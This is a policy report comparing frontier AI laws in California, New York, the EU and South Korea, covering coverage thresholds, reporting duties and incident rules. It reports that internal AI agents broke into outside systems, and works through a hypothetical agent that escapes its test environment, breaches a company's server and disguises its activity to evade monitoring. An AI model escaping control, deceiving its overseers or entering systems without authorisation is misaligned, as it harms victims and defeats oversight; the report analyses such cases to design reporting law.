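New York weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect. The first version required developers to have outsiders evaluate their models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that this requirement met fierce opposition and that the signed text only makes developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Illinois has since approved SB 315, which requires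 outside evaluation.

New York has been setting up the offices that will run the RAISE Act. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire in September, just over three months before the law was due to start. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

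New York's incident reports, like California's, will be exempt from public records law (Bot Mutiny, *NY RAISE Act*, 2026). The quality of oversight will therefore depend heavily on the few officials who can read them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that the state share confidential reports securely with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would let more officials study the same evidence without requiring developers to write more.

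### South Korea's year of grace

South Korea's government suspended fines under the AI Basic Act for the law's first year, until January 2027. The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, has asked for a longer suspension because the detailed standards are still unsettled. It argues that fining companies before the standards are settled would cause confusion. Small firms and start-ups also say they are not ready, according to the journalist 김시소 (2026), in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”*.

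Businesses have an interest in postponing fines, but others also complain that the law is unclear. At an event in Seoul in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said it was unclear who had to do what under the law. Kang also said the law lacked adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident (김동원, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*, 2026). *AI기본법 시행 반년* (이데일리, 2026) reported that uncertainty about which systems counted as "high-impact" was already a problem six months after the law took effect.

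Another business group, the Federation of Korean Industries, proposed 19 changes in October. It objected that systems used only by a company's own staff can fall under the same rules as services for customers, according to 박동해 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*. Exempting internal systems may be reasonable for an office assistant, but it would be dangerous for frontier developers, whose internal agents caused the summer's hacks.

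Some of the nine amendment bills of summer 2026 would tighten the rules, and others would loosen them. 안 describes one that would make businesses set limits on what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Another would classify AI that assigns tasks to workers as high-impact. Of the bills that would loosen the rules, one would drop the labelling requirement for simple edits such as colour correction, and one would confirm that developers may train AI on non-personal data.

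In November the government responded to the risk of overlapping rules by saying it would rely first on the Basic Act and existing statutes, and write separate laws only for gaps such as defence and security, according to 서울신문's *AI 입법 중복 막는다* (2026).

Korea's experience over the year is a warning for Japan, which also plans to settle important criteria after its bill. A grace period protects companies from fines, but they can do little to prepare if officials haven't finished the standards. Extending the grace period would protect them for longer but also prolong their uncertainty. However, most of the Korean complaints concern uses of AI rather than foundation models, so a law limited to a few frontier developers should confuse fewer companies.

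### Federal attempts to override the states

American developers also cannot be sure the state laws will survive. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1, according to the newsletter AI Central. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national framework that would override state laws.

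An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed such a framework. SB 53 remained in force, and New York was still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. The administration's position had also become more complicated. After Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April because of the model's hacking ability, the White House briefly considered requiring government review of such models, but settled on a voluntary scheme in June.

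OpenAI has proposed a compromise called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the main state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law and then stop states from adding their own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). This would save developers from following several similar sets of rules, but it could also lock in the state laws' weaknesses just as California is trying to correct them. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed making California's SB 53 the national standard because its lack of verification would then extend to the whole country.

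CSIS argues that the states are useful testing grounds and that Congress could pass a national law sooner by learning from them. The patchwork of state laws is probably only a modest burden for now, because the laws resemble one another. SB 53 also allows California to accept reports made under a suitable federal standard in place of those the state requires. If states start to adopt measures as different as SB 27, the case for a single national rule will grow stronger.

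### What companies were already doing

Much of what these laws require was normal practice at the leading developers before the laws took effect. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including state bills, the EU code and the voluntary Seoul commitments that leading AI companies made in May 2024. All nine asked developers to assess and reduce risks, and to write a safety framework and publish at least part of it. The state bills that stayed close to industry practice became law, while the most demanding one failed.

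A safety framework that a company published in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that SB 53 made the company more careful. Similarly, if a developer already employed ten people to write such documents, the law added only the cost of the extra staff the developer hired afterwards. The similarity between the laws' requirements and what companies already did may also explain why these laws have some support among advocates of free markets. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

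California's law probably doesn't explain why OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, because the state said the hack fell below the law's threshold. OpenAI may have acted voluntarily or with its EU duties in mind.

Some changes are easier to attribute to the laws. Developers now have to send California regular summaries of internal risks, and New York is making the largest ones register. When the AI Office found the voluntary documents inadequate, it had the power to demand answers. Companies also now face legal risk, at least in California, if they drop a published commitment. This last change may prove the most important, but it will be hard to observe because companies rarely announce that they wanted to break a promise and decided against it.

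### Has innovation slowed?

The best data on the effects of these laws come from model releases. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, at about 26% of its releases.

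The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of them. The main cause was data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. Britain has no equivalent of the Act, but the researchers attribute the gap between the two markets to how data protection law was applied. The two have similar laws, but the EU enforced its own more strictly and was slower to issue guidance on how the rules applied to language models.

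Delays also became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, with the EU's duties on developers already in force, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. The companies had built up their legal departments, and European regulators had clarified how data protection law applied to them. Either change could explain the trend without the AI Act having sped up releases.

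The study covers only ten months of the Act's duties on foundation models and ends before enforcement began, as *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) also reports. The researchers left out Chinese developers and smaller European ones. They inferred companies' reasons for delays from public sources, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator for a delay that has other causes. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider the risk of delays when they design and apply AI rules.

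A count of delayed models also doesn't show who has to wait. The longest gap in EU access to the highest-ranked model was 71 days, when Anthropic kept the web version of Claude 3 Opus from EU users. Businesses could build on the model through Anthropic's API from the first day, so the delay slowed adoption by ordinary users much more than it held back downstream companies.

In June 2026, the US government caused the year's sharpest interruption when it used export controls to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. Anthropic withdrew both models. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. Anyone comparing the number of models available in Europe before and after August 2026 will have to separate the AI Act's effect from that of events like this.

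The laws may still have held back innovation, even though new models have kept appearing steadily. Suppose a developer released six models in the year before a law and ten in the year after. The law might have had no effect, or it might have prevented an eleventh release while cheaper computing and stronger competition produced the four extra ones. Comparing the two years cannot distinguish these cases. A release count also leaves out the time safety researchers spend on filings, the features lawyers remove, and the downstream companies that choose a less useful model because its contract is simpler.

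No study comparable to the work on the GDPR has yet examined how the AI laws affect investment and new firms. Such a study would be difficult in California. SB 53 places most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so any harm to start-ups would have to be indirect. Developers in other states may also have to comply if they sell their models in California, so those states would make a poor comparison group. And investors knew from 2024 that California might regulate frontier models, so some may have changed their plans long before the law took effect.

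South Korea may allow a better test, because its law covers many ordinary businesses and its fines have a definite starting date. If the fines begin in January 2027, researchers could compare Korean companies that provide high-impact AI with similar companies that do not, before and after that month. Officials would first need to settle which companies count as providing high-impact AI.

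## Which developers should the law cover?

A company cannot prepare for a law until it knows whether the law covers it. Lawmakers can choose from five main tests: how much computing power went into training the model, how much the developer earns, what the model can do, how many people use it, and whether the government has designated the company or its model as covered. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with the test that best fits the law's purpose. Lawmakers should then ask how early a company can apply the test, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result.

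| Test | Example | When a company can know |
|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | More than 10²⁵ operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in California | Usually before training |
| **Revenue** | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, in California | At the start of each year |
| **Measured capability** | Matching or exceeding the most advanced models, in the EU | After testing the trained model |
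| **Number of users** | 10,000 registered business users, a factor in EU designation | After release |
| **Designation** | A decision by the European Commission | When the decision arrives |

Outside checks matter because companies have an obvious reason to decide that a rule doesn't apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing an earlier AI rule in New York, that a law that leaves this decision to companies may achieve little.

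### The compute thresholds now in law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. The EU presumes that a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) poses "systemic risk", so its developer must carry out safety evaluations and report incidents. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. 日本時事新聞 found the same two figures in a comparison prepared for Japan's working group in October 2026. South Korea's enforcement decree also starts from 10²⁶ FLOP, but a model must meet further criteria before the safety duties apply.

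For many large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it.

| Model | Calculation | Training compute | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
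|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) multiply the number of chips by their running time, top speed and average utilisation. At the chip speed and 50% utilisation assumed in one of the Commission's examples, 10,000 chips would reach the EU threshold in about 23 days and California's in nearly eight months. Using that many chips takes planning, so a developer can usually tell before training whether it will cross either threshold.

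The rule is difficult to apply to models near the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error margin of 30%. A model with 110 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses an estimated 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold, but the true figure could be as high as 1.3 × 10²⁵. The developer has to keep tracking compute and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, so notice can be due before training begins.

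### Why compute thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to cross it, including some that are far behind the leaders. Better training methods also let developers produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may stay below the threshold.

The EU has already run into the first problem. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models might soon pass a threshold based on 2023 technology. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, but had not committed to doing so by then. France and Germany had pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A higher threshold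 would spare those companies, but it would also exempt models that are trained more efficiently.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, makes the second problem worse. Under the EU guidelines, the small model's developer does not have to count the compute used to train the large model, but must count the compute used to generate any training text that is not public. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above writes 5 trillion tokens, and a 30-billion-parameter model learns from them. Writing the text takes about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and training the small model takes 9 × 10²³. The total is about half the EU threshold, although the large model is well above it.

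Ravindran and colleagues explain that distillation can pass reasoning abilities from frontier models to much smaller ones, but that progress still depends on the large models. So a compute threshold would probably cover the developer of the original model. It might miss a different company that distilled the model and released the result without the original safeguards.

Developers also train models further after the first large run, often by rewarding them for solving problems correctly. California and the EU both count this training toward their thresholds when the original developer does it. In the EU, the developer's later versions all count as the same model, so the total keeps growing. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example would cross the EU threshold after another 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, perhaps long after its release. To know this in advance, its developer would have to plan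 updates as carefully as the first training run.

Neither threshold counts the computing used to run a finished model. That omission matters more as developers get better results by letting models work for longer or in large groups. Ravindran and colleagues describe how OpenAI used around 10,000 AI agents to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. The agents worked for 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. Under a compute threshold, the underlying model has the same legal status whether a customer runs one agent or 10,000.

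Despite these faults, training compute lets a developer know earlier than any other measure of a model whether the law will apply. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that if lawmakers use training compute at all, it works best as an easy first filter to find developers that need a closer look.

### California's SB 1047 and the argument about size

SB 1047, a bill Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, also used size to decide which models to cover. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety protocols, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors.

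In the veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

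Later events have supported the point about smaller models. Bommasani and colleagues cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small organisation developing a hugely influential and potentially risky model. But a law that covered smaller models would reach more start-ups, which could conflict with Newsom's aim of protecting innovation. Like BSA's case for regulating high-risk uses, the argument about settings is weak when a model can help attackers, because they choose the setting themselves.

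SB 1047's cost test would also have become outdated. Developers would have valued their computing at market prices, so as prices fell, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would eventually have cost less than $100 million, and the law would not have covered it. The test would have exempted companies with modest budgets, but falling prices would not have made the models any safer.

A year later Newsom signed a law that also selects developers by size. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, reworked SB 53 after the governor's expert group emphasised transparency and reporting. SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold but replaced the training-cost test with one based on the developer's revenue. The duties changed much more, since the new law requires disclosure but not audits or a shutdown mechanism. These lighter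 duties make an imperfect threshold easier to accept, because they place less of a burden on a company that is wrongly covered.

California's legislators accepted that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They did not claim to have answered the objection raised in the veto.

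### Revenue and start-ups

Under SB 53, a frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue. A company that passes the compute threshold must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. A start-up below that revenue level is therefore still covered if it passes the compute threshold, but it has much less to write.

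Revenue is easy to check, and once a company closes its accounts, it knows which duties apply to it for the whole year. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large group from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales would get the lighter duties, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

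Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of ordinary measures of company size because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look fairly small by number of employees, while a giant company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. California avoids covering that kind of giant by requiring a company to pass the compute threshold first. Its two levels of duty also soften the kind of sudden increase in costs that led French firms to stay below 50 employees.

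European start-ups are more likely to reach a lower EU threshold. The Commission generally treats a model as a foundation model if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. On the hardware assumptions above, 100 chips would perform that many operations in 23 days. Both models in the worked example exceed this threshold, so the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model would normally need technical documentation and a copyright policy in the EU, even though the systemic-risk duties would not apply.

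Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission's draft set this lower line at 10²². The Commission raised it after deciding that several of the small models behind the draft figure were unrepresentative, because academics and other non-commercial groups had built them for research. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met even the higher figure, and another 126 that possibly did. That would be far too many models for the heavier duties of a frontier law.

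The lower threshold is also only an indicator. A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech or play chess is not a foundation model under the guidelines. In exceptional cases, a model trained with fewer than 10²³ operations can count as one if it performs a wide range of tasks well. These exceptions make the law fit the technology better, but a small company may need a lawyer to decide whether its product is general enough to be covered.

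### What capability tests add

A capability test measures what a model can do, so it is the closest match to the purpose of a law about cyberattacks and weapons. Officials might test whether a model can find unknown weaknesses in software, break into a practice network without help, or guide a beginner through a dangerous experiment. The law would cover a small distilled model that passed, but not a huge model that could only forecast the weather.

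A threshold based on capability tests also gives companies the least help with planning. A developer can calculate a model's compute before training, but it cannot test the model's abilities until the model exists. Ravindran and colleagues review research in which some abilities appeared suddenly as models grew, though part of the effect may come from how researchers score the tests. If the sudden gains are real, results from a smaller version cannot reliably show whether the full model will meet the threshold. A developer might learn only after finishing training that it needed safeguards and records for that training.

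The result also depends on how the tester runs the test. A model may fail with one attempt but succeed with a hundred, or with better tools. Two honest laboratories could therefore disagree about whether the law covers the same model. A company that wants to avoid the law could choose conditions that make its model more likely to fail, or test less.

The EU's definition adds another uncertainty. A model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the Commission does not treat this as a fixed level. This keeps the standard current, but whether a company's model meets it depends partly on what rivals release. A fixed list of dangerous tasks would be more predictable, though officials would have to update it when they discovered a new danger.

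Japan faces the same choice with its plan to decide coverage by performance and domestic use. One member of its working group expected developers to need less compute in future and therefore wanted to measure abilities as well. That could make developers less certain whether the law covers them, a problem members had also warned about. Officials could address both concerns by publishing the tests, conditions and thresholds well before the duties begin. A developer could then test early versions and ask Japan AISI for a provisional view before paying for the final training run.

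### Counting users or naming companies

The number of users shows how many people a failure could affect. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, puts heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A developer can prepare as its user count approaches the threshold, although sudden growth may leave it little time. Officials would also have to define a user, because one business customer might offer the model to a million people.

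The number of people who use a model is a poor guide to its catastrophic risk. A terrorist group needs only one copy of a model, and an internal model may have no customers. The OpenAI agent that breached the Australian Medicare website ran on an unreleased model, so a test that counted only that model's users would have missed it. Lawmakers can miss fewer such models by counting users across the whole company and then covering all its powerful models, including those it uses only internally.

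The EU partly covers internal models in another way. The Commission treats a model as on the market if the developer uses it for internal work that is essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the law because it stays in-house. A model used only for experiments is harder to classify because the Act has a research exemption.

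The European Commission can decide that a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations has abilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it can consider the size of the training data, test results and the number of users. This designation lets the EU cover an efficient or distilled model without lowering the threshold for everyone.

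A company knows when the law covers it, because its duties begin when the Commission tells it that it has been designated. Before that, it can only guess how officials will weigh the criteria. Officials may also overlook a company they know little about, or face political pressure not to designate a local one. Published criteria and a right to respond would make designation more predictable, and notifications of large training runs would help officials find the companies the law should cover.

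A developer whose model exceeds the 10²⁵ compute threshold can also seek an exemption by arguing, from test results or forecasts, that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer has to supply the evidence and cannot use its safeguards as grounds for exemption. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, so a careful company will plan to comply even if it seeks an exemption.

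For a law like Japan's, the most predictable arrangement would apply these tests in sequence. Before a training run above a compute threshold, a developer would only have to send the government a one-page notice of its plans. Most start-ups would never have to file anything. Officials would then test the model's abilities and designate it if they exceeded published limits. The developer would have a fixed period to comply, except in an emergency. Officials could also designate a smaller model if there was evidence that it was dangerous.

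### Companies that modify a model

A downstream company can change a model for far less than it cost to build. Under the EU guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is that the changes use one-third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost more than most downstream companies could afford.

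If the company does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead set the limit at one-third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary foundation model. Suppose a company trains the 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10²² operations. This is far below the limit of 2.1 × 10²⁴ that applies when the original total is known, but a company that does not know the total and cannot estimate it would exceed the replacement limit and may have become a provider.

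Original developers could prevent this by publishing their compute totals, or at least giving them to customers. Doing so would cost them almost nothing and might save a small company a good deal of legal work. A company that does cross the compute threshold with an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company also takes on the heavier safety duties.

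SB 53 appears to cover almost none of the companies that adapt someone else's model. The law counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total computing, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass 10²⁶ operations. A business that adapts a model for accountants would use far less.

Both approaches protect downstream innovation, but compute is a particularly poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Someone may be able to weaken a model's safeguards with far less than one-third of the compute used to train the original. The EU's broader standard could still cover such a change if the change significantly altered the model's systemic risk. Lawmakers could make the law clearer by exempting ordinary adaptations while covering any business that deliberately removes protections against the specified dangers and then offers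 the model to others.

### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models deserve some relief from these duties because researchers and start-ups can study and adapt the models without asking permission. The EU exempts developers of qualifying free and open-source models from most documentation duties and, if based outside the EU, from appointing a European representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, since anyone with the weights can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall every copy.

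To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model freely. A ban on commercial use or a special licence for services with many users disqualifies the model. The developer also cannot charge for access. These conditions are fairly easy to check before release, although a start-up that planned to earn money from its model may have to choose between the income and the exemption.

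The law is harder to apply to a powerful model whose developer nobody can identify. Every test in this section assumes someone can answer questions about the model. An anonymous developer will not report its compute or revenue, and it may not know how many people have downloaded the weights. Officials can still test the model's abilities, but they have nobody to send the result to.

EU rules partly address developers that avoid the EU market. If the original developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product there becomes the model's provider. Without such an exclusion, the original developer usually remains responsible, even if officials cannot find that developer.

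Japan could instead place limited duties on any business that offers the public a service built on a dangerous model with no reachable developer. The business could not explain how the model was trained, but it could test its own service, block dangerous requests, keep records and report serious incidents. The government could publish a list of these models so that start-ups could check whether the duties would apply before choosing what to build on. These measures would not stop a criminal from running a model's weights on a private computer.

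## What should developers report, when and to whom?

Developers covered by the law may have to produce four kinds of report: a public safety framework, a report on each new model, regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and incident reports. Each gives officials different information and takes a different amount of work. California, New York and the EU ask for all four in some form. Japan's outline mentions only incident reports and answers to officials' requests.

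### Safety frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover. They include how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

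A framework contains little information about any particular model, but it lets outsiders compare what the company does with what it promised. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments for its latest models, including for "loss of control" dangers, despite having committed to do so, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The group needed no inside access to make the accusation, whether or not the accusation is right.

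A company can protect itself from such accusations by promising less. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. New York's final text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, which leaves less room for vague language. Singer and colleagues say the level of detail is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Officials could set that level by publishing an example framework that names the tests, the results that would trigger action and the person responsible.

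The leading developers had frameworks before the laws required them, so they mainly have to keep theirs up to date. A new entrant has to write one from scratch, which may take months.

### Reports at release

In California and New York, any frontier developer releasing a new model must publish a few basic facts about it, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. This should take little work. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

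These summaries let customers and researchers see which dangers the developer looked for before release, and let officials notice when a developer stops running a test that it ran on its previous model. Testing accounts for most of the expense, so if the developer would have tested the model anyway, the law adds only the expense of writing the report. Both states accept a report within a longer document the company already publishes.

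The reporting burden depends heavily on what counts as a new model. Both states also require a report for a "substantially modified" version, and each developer defines that term in its own framework. A company that updates its models every few weeks could be writing reports almost continuously. The EU's code of practice deals with this by excusing developers from publishing a summary when a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. Japan could similarly accept a one-page update listing only what has changed.

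### Models that never leave the company

A release report would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare website, because they were running inside OpenAI. California requires confidential quarterly summaries that do cover models running inside a developer. New York requires them too, but a developer needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule.

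This is the only routine report officials receive about a model before the public can use it, and it may be the most valuable of the four. But it covers only the assessments that a company chooses to make. A better rule would require each company to report, at a minimum, which unreleased models its staff use, what those models can access, how much of their activity the company monitors, and what has gone wrong since the last summary.

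In evidence it gave in Japan, Anthropic suggested a risk report every six months. That would halve the number of reports, but a developer might train a model, use it internally and replace it between one report and the next. A short quarterly summary with a fuller annual report would probably suit both sides better.

### What counts as an incident

California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which is much narrower than the EU's. Their definition depends partly on "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

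| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the developer must report** | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Same as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
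| **First deadline** | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| **Imminent danger to life** | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| **First report** | The date, a short description, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use | Same as California | The dates, harm, victims, chain of events, model involved and response |
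| **Follow-up** | Optional | Optional | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

The EU column lists what signatories of the code have promised. Whether or not they have signed, the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, so developers still have to decide how bad a breach must be before they report it.

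New York's deadline did not change during a long negotiation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### One break-in under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer is testing how well an agent can hack. On 1 March the agent escapes its test environment, enters a delivery company's server and copies customer records. An engineer at the developer discovers this on 10 March. The delivery company spends $200,000 on repairs, and nobody is hurt.

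In California the developer probably has nothing to report. The model escaped its control, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage is far below $1 billion. Only the clause on deception might apply. If the agent disguised its activity to evade the developer's monitoring, lawyers could argue over whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. They could also argue over whether the test was designed to bring out such behaviour, since the clause excludes such tests. If the clause did apply, the report would be due on 25 March.

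The answer would be the same in New York because it uses the same definition. A report would be due by 13 March if the deception clause applied. Otherwise, no report would be required.

Under the EU code, the developer should report the break-in by 15 March if it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer would then update the AI Office at least every four weeks. If it resolved the incident on 30 April, its final report would be due by 29 June, with an analysis of the cause and any failed safeguards. The developer might still argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the test.

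Now suppose the server belonged to a hospital and a patient died because of the break-in. All three sets of rules would require a report, due by 13 March in New York and 25 March in California. The deadline under the EU code would still be 15 March, or 12 March if the break-in had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

The delivery company's case resembles the Hugging Face hack, which California's law did not require OpenAI to report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. It adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation, and that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, AI developers and the companies that had been hacked. Officials therefore need a definition of a reportable incident that covers a model's unauthorised entry into someone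 else's system even when it causes little damage, because the next agent to escape in the same way may do more harm.

A short deadline need not burden developers much if the first report is short. California's form requires only four facts, which a developer could supply within 72 hours about as easily as within 15 days. New York's deadline also runs from when the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred, so the company cannot postpone its report by continuing to investigate. It would be most useful to combine New York's deadline and California's short form with the EU's later updates, which give engineers time to find the cause.

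None of these rules requires the developer to tell the delivery company. California can share incident reports within the state and with the federal government, but the statute does not mention foreign governments. A report to California about the Medicare breach might therefore never have reached Australia. A reporting law should require the developer to warn the victim directly, and it should let the regulator alert other governments.

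### Lessons from pilots and data breaches

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after misunderstanding the same approach instructions. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA began to collect the reports instead. It removes names before it shares what it learns. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots with another violation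 in the previous five years. The system has received more than two million reports.

Anonymity would work less well for AI. If an agent escaped from one of five developers, a summary of the incident would not keep the developer's name secret for long. But Japan could copy NASA's separation of learning from punishment. Japan AISI could receive and analyse reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, while another body handled penalties. Leniency for companies that report themselves would give them another reason to do so.

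Fear of punishment can also stop whole companies from reporting problems. In 2016, while American officials were investigating Uber over an earlier breach, hackers stole data on 57 million of its customers and drivers. The company paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the theft secret for a year.

The GDPR has the opposite problem of producing too many trivial reports. It gives organisations 72 hours to notify a regulator of a personal data breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office received about 14,000 notifications in the first year, up from about 3,300 the year before. It closed more than 12,000 of these cases. Only about 17.5% of the closed cases required further action from the organisation, and fewer than 0.5% led to a fine or an improvement plan. A senior official at the regulator said in September 2018 that about a third of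 callers to its breach line decided, after talking to staff, that they did not need to report.

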